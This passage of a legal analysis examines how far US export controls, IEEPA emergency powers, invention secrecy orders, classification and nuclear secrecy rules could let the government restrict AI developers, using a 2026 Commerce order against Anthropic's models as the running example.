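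But Lutnick's order applied to the "model", and Mayer Brown believes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology under the EAR has to be information required for some other item, and Lutnick named none. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", which officials might cite, but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before AI models like Claude existed.

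For ordinary users, the government also had to overcome BIS's past guidance on remote access. The most inventive argument it could make is that access to a model amounts to a release of the technology, because the model's answers alone can transfer its abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

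Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS has also stated that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release. The comparison is persuasive when applied to a lawyer in Ohio with a Canadian passport who asks Fable 5 to check a contract. It is weaker when applied to an account that sends millions of systematic queries, because that user is trying to extract the technology and may succeed. Commerce could have written an order against such accounts.

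Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, went further. According to Gizmodo, he argued that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Lutnick had required a license to export the models, and under BIS's past guidance a chatbot user does not receive an export. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online worldwide and still obeyed the letter, as long as it withheld the weights from its foreign staff.

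### From foreign users to American ones

Anthropic did not rely on that reading. The company had about an hour and a half to decide whether to risk criminal charges on a novel legal argument. It also had to negotiate with officials and was preparing to list on the stock market. An order can have effects well beyond what a court would enforce, because the recipient has to obey the broadest plausible meaning until someone clarifies it.

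The domestic shutdown resulted from the way Anthropic sold the models. A company can block a country fairly easily by checking where its users connect from. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* explains that a company cannot block a nationality unless it knows the identity of every user. Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Brazilian student in Boston from an American one. Business customers may also have built Claude into tools that their foreign employees use, and even a customer that promised to keep foreigners out would have needed time to find every such tool.

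Much of the harm fell on American companies. One of them, Legion LegalTech, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to vacate the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the government of exceeding its authority under ECRA. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to enjoin.

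The June 26 letter extended this domestic effect. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the organizations that the government had approved, so for those few days Commerce was choosing which American institutions could use an American model. This applied even to institutions that had never formally needed Commerce's permission, such as an American hospital staffed entirely by US citizens.

This effect would be smaller for a developer that had prepared for it. If Anthropic had already verified its users' citizenship or residency, it could have kept serving Americans on June 12 and cut off everyone else. A month's notice might have let it do the same for large business customers. Identity checks would cost money and drive away some users, but they would remove much of Commerce's leverage over the domestic market. The order did not stop Anthropic from training models or from letting its American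 staff use these two internally.

Commerce also has a reason to use the power sparingly. William Reinsch, who once ran the department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls lead foreign buyers to switch suppliers and foreign countries to develop their own technology. He cites satellites, encryption and semiconductors as earlier examples. According to a later analysis in Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana was soon advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Reinsch does not think leaving the models uncontrolled would have been safe, however, and he doubts that any technical fix for jailbreaks will last.

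## Emergency economic powers under IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate dealings that involve a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. It is the legal basis for most American sanctions. IEEPA covers services and investments as well as goods, software and technology, so it is better suited than the export regulations to foreign customers who only send questions to a model. But an exception for information protects some of what AI companies sell abroad, and the act gives the president no general power over American companies' business at home. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not use IEEPA to impose tariffs.

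### The emergency and the foreign threat

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress extended that wartime law to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, giving presidents sweeping control over domestic as well as foreign transactions (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA in 1977. IEEPA kept most of the old powers over foreign transactions but dropped the power over purely domestic ones.

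Before using these powers, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the statute as published by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), requires that the threat come wholly or substantially from outside the United States and limits use of the powers to dealing with that threat. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately on why the threat is extraordinary and what he intends to do.

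These conditions rarely stop a president, because courts are very reluctant to question a president's judgment that an emergency exists. A president could easily point to an AI threat from abroad, such as foreign hackers stealing model weights or a foreign army using an American model. It would be harder to present an American developer losing control of its own model as a foreign threat, because the danger would start in the United States.

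### What the president can order

Section 1702 lets the president investigate, block, regulate, compel, void or prohibit a wide range of dealings in foreign property, including buying, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. He may act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". In practice, the government freezes bank accounts, forbids sales, cancels contracts and then licenses the exceptions it wants. It can also demand records and sworn reports about any covered transaction. Unlike section 705 of the DPA, IEEPA does not require officials to check first whether another agency already has the data.

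The maximum criminal penalties match those for export offenses. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation by the Treasury) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government can impose them without proving that the company meant to break the law. A company that obeys an order in good faith has a defense if it is sued for doing so, so a developer that cancelled a foreign customer's contract under an IEEPA order would not owe the customer damages.

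The owner of frozen property keeps title to it but cannot sell or use it without a license. The Trading with the Enemy Act had also let the president take title to foreign property, but Congress left that power out of IEEPA. After the September 11 attacks, Congress restored a narrow version. If the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, the president may now confiscate property, but only if it belongs to a foreign person, organization or country that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. In March 2003, President George W. Bush used this power to take Iraqi state funds held in American accounts, according to Counsel Stack's *Presidential authorities*.

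### The foreign interest

IEEPA's most important limit for AI developers is that it covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". This includes a foreign customer's prepaid account and a data center owned by a foreign company. It can also include an American company's own assets. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an American charity. The charity held legal title, but the court gave more weight to whether foreigners would benefit from the money.

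A foreign shareholder in an AI developer owns shares in the company, not the company's weights, chips or buildings. The Supreme Court applied this ordinary rule of corporate law in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). Similarly, OFAC treats a company as frozen only if sanctioned people or entities together own at least half of it. If a Gulf state's investment fund owned 5% of a developer, the president could therefore reach the fund's shares but probably not the developer's research.

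A court would be unlikely to hold that having foreign shareholders is enough to bring a company's domestic transactions under IEEPA. Government lawyers could argue that the words "any interest" cover more than ownership, and that a shareholder has an economic interest in everything the company does. But foreigners hold shares in nearly every large listed American company, so this reading would apply IEEPA to most of the economy and restore the power over domestic transactions that Congress removed in 1977.

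### Information and the TikTok orders

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover information in any format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. A separate exception protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

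Both exceptions helped defeat President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 he prohibited transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and the Commerce Department then told app stores to stop offering the app and internet companies to stop supporting it. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it would have taken effect. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked the wider set of restrictions in a suit by three TikTok creators, and Nichols did the same in December.

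The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not users' videos. The judges answered that cutting off those dealings would indirectly stop people from exchanging the videos, which the statute forbids the government to do. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021 before an appeals court could rule, so these decisions do not bind other courts. In 2024 Congress passed a new law without this exception to force a sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

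LawAI noted in 2024 that it is unclear whether model weights are informational materials. A developer would argue that weights are a data file and that the exception covers every format. The government would reply that nearly all the items on Congress's list are things people read, watch or hear, and that nobody can read weights. OFAC's regulations on Iran also exclude software subject to the export regulations from the exception. This helps the government more with closed weights than with openly released weights, which the export regulations mostly do not cover.

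A chatbot's answers look more like publications, but OFAC's regulations generally limit the exception to material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A newspaper article meets that test, but a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. A developer could argue that the statute contains no such condition, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

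The exception does not cover items controlled under certain sections of an older export law. Counsel Stack notes that Congress repealed those sections in 2018. The government could argue that the cross-reference survives, because courts often read a reference to a specific provision as meaning the provision as it stood when Congress wrote the reference. That argument would matter if Commerce put model weights back on its control list.

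### How an emergency ends

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The president can also end it by proclamation. Renewal is usually routine. By September 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies that invoked IEEPA, and 46 were still in effect, according to Casey's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The oldest, which President Carter declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis, was renewed in November 2025, as the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows.

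Congress could originally end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that such resolutions are unconstitutional. Congress then switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so it normally needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that he wants to keep. In 2019 it twice passed resolutions to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, which did not rest on IEEPA, and failed to override either veto. Casey and colleagues found that Congress did not attempt to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023.

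### Foreign technology, cloud customers and investment in China

Presidents have used IEEPA on technology mainly to keep foreign suppliers out of the American market and to stop Americans from helping foreign rivals. For the first purpose, President Trump's Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 lets Commerce prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, if the transactions pose an undue risk. In 2024 Commerce used the resulting rules to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could also use them against a Chinese AI model that American power companies had built into their control systems. A ban on a Chinese chatbot for the general public would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because its users could make the same argument that TikTok's users made.

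A rule proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign entity that could result in the training of an advanced AI model usable for malicious cyber activity. LawAI traces the legal basis to an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. The foreign interest that IEEPA requires was easy to identify, because every reported transaction would have involved a foreign customer.

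Commerce had not made the proposed rule final when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, which had called for the reports on training. But the identity checks also rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term in January 2021 and which Biden's order had only built on. The proposal would have covered a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, a case that Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access apparently leaves out. IEEPA would also let the president forbid that rental altogether. The provider could not easily invoke the law's exception for information, because computing power is not information.

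Biden used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese companies in Executive Order 14105 of August 2023. The concern was that American investors bring these companies more than money. A notice renewing the emergency past August 2025, published by GovInfo, refers to "intangible benefits" that accompany American investments and help companies succeed, which can include managerial help and introductions to customers. Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025 and cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. They prohibit Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system for military use or mass surveillance, or one trained with more than 10^25 operations. Investors must notify the Treasury if the company's model was trained with more than 10^23 operations but falls outside the ban.

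In December 2025 Congress wrote controls on outbound investment into the Defense Production Act as part of the annual defense policy act, so the controls will no longer depend on a yearly emergency renewal. The new law extends them beyond China to other adversaries, including Russia and Iran, and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules. The controls limit how American funds invest in China, but they don't restrict what American developers build in the United States.

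### The tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a president's power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA includes the power to tax them. In 2025, Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods, plus a separate tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, affirming a lower court's decision against both sets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

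Chief Justice John Roberts first noted that none of the nine verbs in section 1702 refers to tariffs or duties, although Congress uses those words whenever it delegates the tariff power. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also applies the word "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in the act's almost 50 years.

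The government's most intuitive argument was that a president who can ban an import must be able to take a milder step, such as taxing it. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from the powers IEEPA grants because it raises revenue from Americans. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted the government's argument in dissent.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about part of the reasoning. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. A president who wants to extend IEEPA to AI would have to persuade at least two of these six justices.

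The ruling does not affect ordinary sanctions. Roberts described IEEPA's nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A ban on selling model access to a foreign army fits that description well. Courts would strike down a charge on every query from abroad, even if the president could have banned the queries. A developer could also cite the ruling to challenge a demand for a share of its foreign revenue in return for a license. A license that required a security test would be easier to defend, because IEEPA mentions licenses and a test raises no revenue.

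The tariffs remained in force for about a year while the cases went through the courts, so an AI company can't count on a quick victory like TikTok's, even with a good legal argument.

### An order to freeze a foreign investor's stake

Suppose the president finds that a Chinese investment fund is passing an American AI developer's secrets to the Chinese military, and freezes the fund's 8% stake in the developer. Courts would probably uphold the order, because the threat comes from abroad, the shares are property in which a foreign national has an interest, and freezing assets is the most familiar use of IEEPA. The fund could not sell its shares, vote them or collect dividends without a license. It could challenge the evidence, but the government may show a judge classified evidence that the fund's lawyers never see.

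The fund would probably not be entitled to compensation either. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a businessman whose stock options expired while the government had them frozen. But the government could not take ownership of the fund's shares unless it met the conditions for confiscation.

If the US government used IEEPA to freeze a foreign fund that owned a minority stake in an AI developer, the developer would continue to train and sell models, because the freeze would not extend to the company. If the fund owned more than half, OFAC would treat the developer as frozen too, and its American customers would need a license to pay it. Officials would more often use CFIUS to review a new foreign investment, but they could use IEEPA to freeze an existing stake immediately.

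### An order to cut off users in one country

If the president forbade American developers to provide models to anyone in China, each Chinese customer's account or contract would supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. IEEPA covers services, so the government would not have to prove that a user receives the model itself. The need to prove this was the main weakness of Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic. The president could also name one country and tie the order to a threat from there, instead of cutting off the whole world.

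The information exception is the main obstacle. If a student in Shanghai asks a model to explain a poem, a ban on the service would indirectly stop the text of the answer from crossing the border. The *TikTok* decisions support the developer. The government would rely on OFAC's rule about material that already exists and argue that a model performs work for its user, as an engineer or accountant does. That argument is persuasive for an AI agent that writes software on a company's servers or operates its machines, but weaker for a chatbot that answers history questions.

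A court could therefore uphold the ban for coding agents and business customers but block it for ordinary chat. The order would be legally safer if the government wrote that distinction in from the start. Switching to export law would not by itself avoid the problem, because the Export Control Reform Act incorporates IEEPA's exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4813(b)). Anthropic could have raised the same argument against the June order.

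### An order to license every training run

An order requiring every developer to get a license before training a large model would almost certainly fail, because no foreigner has an interest in the property an American company uses when it trains a model on its own chips in Texas. Even if the chips were made in Taiwan, the manufacturer gave up its interest when it sold them. The statute does mention "licenses", and the president could name a foreign threat, such as theft of the finished weights, but neither would create a foreign interest in the property. Congress removed the power over domestic transactions in 1977, and after *Learning Resources* the government could not expect a court to find that power in the word "regulate".

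The president could require licenses for a smaller group of training runs, those that involve foreign property, which section 1702 covers. This group would include runs in a data center rented from an Emirati company and runs that an American cloud company hosts for a foreign customer. Developers renting foreign-owned data centers could avoid that license requirement by moving their work to American-owned ones.

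LawAI suggested a less direct route, in which the government would require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Most leading developers want foreign customers, so they would probably submit every major model. The evaluation would have to address the declared foreign threat, so it could test whether a model helps foreign hackers but not whether it gives Americans bad medical advice.

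Trump's June 2026 order disclaims mandatory licensing. A later president could replace the order in a day, but IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement would still apply.

### An order to take over an American-owned lab

The president could not use IEEPA to take over an American-owned lab. The lab's weights and data centers are not foreign property, and IEEPA lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack. Even in a war with China, the government could not use IEEPA to take an American developer's model out of fear that China might steal it.

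Government lawyers might instead leave the company's ownership unchanged and rely on the words "direct and compel" to tell it how to run its business, much as Truman did with the steel mills. That might work for the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, since IEEPA lets the president direct the use of foreign property. It would not work for an American-owned lab, which would only have to show that the required foreign interest was missing. Because Congress considered these powers in 1977 and withheld them, a court would probably place the order in Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest. The government would have to look to another law for the power to seize the lab.

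## Secrecy orders, classification and limits on publishing research

The US government has no general power to make a private company keep its research secret. It comes closest with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, even one developed without public money. But the act covers only inventions described in patent applications, so AI developers can avoid it by leaving their most valuable work out of those applications. The government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who produces it. The First Amendment limits all three powers, though it probably protects a research paper better than a file of model weights.

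### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the Patent Office usually publishes the description. During both world wars, Congress let the office withhold patents that might help an enemy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, 35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188, extended that power to peacetime.

The patent office first screens each application against a list of sensitive technologies. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026) reports that the current list is classified. An AI developer therefore can't find out in advance whether its training method is on the list. The 1971 list, which is public, included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable rafts.

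If the Patent Office thinks that publishing a patent application might harm national security, it shows the application to the Pentagon, the Energy Department or another defense agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the office must issue a secrecy order if that agency decides that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that when an invention was already public, the office could do little more than try to persuade the agency to drop its request.

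According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest secrecy orders forbid exports but allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest treat the patent application as classified. An order can also bar a company from describing the invention to employees who did not already know about it. An AI developer under such an order could not explain its own training method to a new engineer without permission.

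A secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it as often as it finds the national interest requires. During a national emergency, the order needs no renewal and lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's December 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force this way until 1979. A president could probably do the same today by citing the act when declaring an emergency over AI.

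Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Patent Office can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim to compensation. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires a license to seek a foreign patent on an American invention until six months after the inventor files at home, so she cannot avoid the act by filing abroad first. She may appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks an appeal is unlikely to succeed, because the inventor may not know why the agency objected.

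### How many orders fall on private inventors

The latest official count is 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. An unofficial source, the video *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 for the following year.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Official figures show the private share only for new orders. In the five fiscal years to September 2024, private inventors received 76 of 674 new orders, or about 11%. The share ranged from 29 of 61 in fiscal 2021 to none of 356 in fiscal 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that the patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so a private applicant's risk of receiving an order is very small. The figures do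 not list inventions by subject, so it is unclear from them whether any order concerns AI.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, through an affiliated foundation, applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told him he could go to prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the office did not justify the secrecy order or say how long it would last.

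Carl Nicolai and his partners received a similar order in April 1978. They had invented the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radios and telephones, and several companies had expressed interest in it, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Time reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they had refused both.

The NSA's research and communications security staff opposed classifying the Phasorphone, according to a declassified history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One senior official, Howard Rosenblum, argued that the underlying technique was so widely known that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations staff disagreed, and their view prevailed. The act requires only the opinion of an agency head, so the Patent Office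 could not have refused the order even if it had known about the objections within the agency.

Both groups of inventors protested, and newspapers reported the dispute widely. No court ruled on either order. The government lifted the one on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October.

The NSA then tried a voluntary system, inviting cryptographers to send it their papers for review before publication. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, and the agency had concerns about only two, which it resolved with the authors. But Wallerstein warned that cryptography was an unusually small field, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. A similar system could not cover AI research as a whole, though it might work for the few companies that train frontier models.

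### What inventors recover

An inventor whose patent application is under a secrecy order can claim compensation once the Patent Office has found that the application would otherwise qualify for a patent. She applies to the agency that requested the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and she can sue for the rest.

Few inventors have sought compensation. The House committee heard that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders the military had requested. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Defense agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy.

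Secrecy makes damages hard to prove, because an inventor who may not show her invention to customers or investors cannot easily prove what they would have paid. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes how the plaintiff in *Constant v. United States* lost for this reason. In 1980 the court let him claim for lost financing and licensing deals, but after a trial it awarded him nothing because his evidence was speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), an appeals court held that inventors must use the act's procedure and cannot instead bring a Fifth Amendment claim that the government took their property. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 over secrecy orders on their invention and settled the next year for $63,000.

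If a secrecy order forced an AI developer to withdraw a model already on sale, the developer would have better evidence of its losses than most of these inventors, because it could point to actual customers and prices. But an order on a training method would not necessarily force a withdrawal. The developer could probably keep selling access to the model as long as users could not work out the method from its answers. Its main loss would then be the chance to license the method, and it would have as much trouble as Constant in proving what that was worth.

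### Training methods kept as trade secrets

The House committee thought the Invention Secrecy Act gave private inventors a bad choice between publishing without patent protection and applying for a patent at the risk of a secrecy order. AI developers can also publish nothing. A company that offers a model over the internet can keep its weights and training methods on its own servers, where rivals cannot take the product apart to copy them. To patent a method, the company would have to explain it, and would struggle to detect a competitor using it in secret. Keeping the method as a trade secret therefore often makes commercial sense. Trade secrets are property that the government might take for compensation, but not under the Invention Secrecy Act.

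Developers do patent some of their work, including Google, which has a patent on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. But Google's researchers also described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and a secrecy order could not have made it secret again. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for inventors who publish before they file. A researcher can now generally publish up to a year before applying for a patent, so officials may not see an invention until it is already public.

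Even a timely order under the Invention Secrecy Act would not stop a rival that discovers the same method independently from publishing it, because the criminal penalty applies only to people who know about the order. An order on one method also does not give the government control over the weights of every model trained with it. The act can keep a particular invention out of the published patent record, but it cannot stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model.

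### Classification through a government contract

The government can classify information even if no one has applied to patent it. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. But the information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the US government, so an official cannot classify OpenAI's private research just by declaring it dangerous.

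Government lawyers would have a weak argument that an export restriction puts a model "under the control" of the government. The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, and no agency originated a private company's model. President Carter's 1978 order more explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the product.

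A contract can give the government that interest. If the Pentagon paid a developer to train a model on intelligence reports, the developer would be producing the weights for the government, and the weights might also reproduce passages from the reports. Officials could classify the weights on either ground, and the developer could not then offer the model to commercial customers. If the Pentagon only bought access to the standard version of Claude, the Pentagon's questions and the model's answers could be classified, but the weights would still be Anthropic's private information.

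It is harder to say what would happen if engineers discovered a better training technique while adapting a commercial model for a classified project. The company would want to use the technique in its public models. Officials could object if the contract gave the government ownership of the technique, or if using it would reveal something classified. A careful developer would settle ownership in the contract and keep the classified project's staff and code separate from its commercial work, but separating staff is difficult when only a few people have the necessary skills.

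A funding agreement can also restrict publication before anyone has classified the results. In 1980 the NSA objected to grant proposals that the cryptographers Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had submitted to the National Science Foundation. The foundation funded Adleman, but its award letter required him to report any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that language and negotiated different terms. Leading AI developers have much more money than a university department, so they could refuse such terms more easily, unless they badly wanted the government's business.

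Developers may also receive classified information without selling anything to the government, for example if officials share details of the classified cyber test that the June 2026 executive order called for. A developer could still publish the results of its own tests, but employees with security clearances could not publish the government's questions or classified findings.

### Nuclear weapons information and the *Progressive* case

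The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information whether or not the government owns it. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen working from library books, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers often call it "born secret".

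The best-known test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had worked out from unclassified sources. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than the harm to free speech from wrongly forbidding it. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had expressly authorized injunctions. In September, before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then published the article.

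This rule already matters for AI, because a model could assemble a weapon design from scattered public facts, much as Morland did. If the design were still secret, the model's answer would be Restricted Data even though no official had seen it. A developer that tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could therefore create information it may not lawfully share. Anthropic has done such testing with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons stockpile.

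The government might go further and argue that the weights of such a model contain Restricted Data, so a court should stop the developer from releasing them. The developer would answer that a model's ability to work out a secret is not the same as data about it. A court would probably want to see the model produce a specific secret before accepting the government's theory. Even then, the theory would cover only nuclear information, because Congress has not made research on hacking or biological weapons secret from the moment it is created.

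### Stopping publication in advance

An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which courts treat as one of the most serious violations of free speech. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart's influential concurrence would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

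Few AI papers would meet that standard. A paper on a more efficient way to train models might help a foreign army eventually, but the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. The government would have a better case against a paper that gave working instructions for disabling the power grid, particularly if nobody else knew how.

Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may fail the same test, because officials issue them without going to court or having to show that the damage would be immediate. The government could reply that an inventor accepts the risk of an order when she applies for a patent, a benefit the government may grant on conditions. That reply is less convincing when the list of sensitive technologies is secret, because an inventor cannot knowingly accept a risk that officials will not describe. She also has trouble getting a judge to hear the argument, because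 the government can invoke state secrets while the order is in force, and she may no longer have standing to sue once it is lifted. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had tested the act against the First Amendment. The Damnjanovics raised the issue in their suit but settled before a court decided it.

People who agreed to secrecy have much weaker First Amendment claims. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book because he had broken an agreement to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information. The government's constitutional position is therefore strongest when it limits publication through a contract or a security clearance.

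### Source code and model weights as speech

If Commerce narrowed the export rules' exemption for published weights to stop an open release, a court would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects weights at all. The nearest precedents are two cases about encryption software from the 1990s, when the government required a license to post it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but export rules required a government license. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that source code can be speech because programmers read it to understand one another's ideas. It struck down the license requirement as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or court review. The full appeals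 court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Because the opinion was withdrawn, other courts may find its reasoning persuasive but are not bound by it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor, Peter Junger, who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should also consider what the code does. The government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. This standard is much easier for the government to meet than the one in the Pentagon Papers case.

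A developer that wanted to publish weights would argue that the weights are part of a scientific exchange. Researchers study them to learn how a model represents facts and to check the developer's claims about it, which they can't do as well by sending the model questions. The government would reply that *Bernstein* depended on people being able to read source code, and that the majority stressed it was not protecting all software. People don't read the billions of numbers in a model to learn the developer's ideas, and most who download weights want to run the model.

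The government's argument is stronger for a finished model than for the code and papers that explain how a developer trained it. A court might reasonably hold that publishing weights is expressive enough to deserve some protection, but apply the *Junger* standard because the main danger comes from running them. The government could then justify a narrow restriction on a model that had proved exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. It would have a much harder time defending a ban on all open weights, or a licensing system with no published criteria. The June 2026 order against Anthropic set no technical standard, so a developer could have challenged it as a prior restraint if it had stopped a planned release of weights.

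## CFIUS review of foreign investment in AI developers

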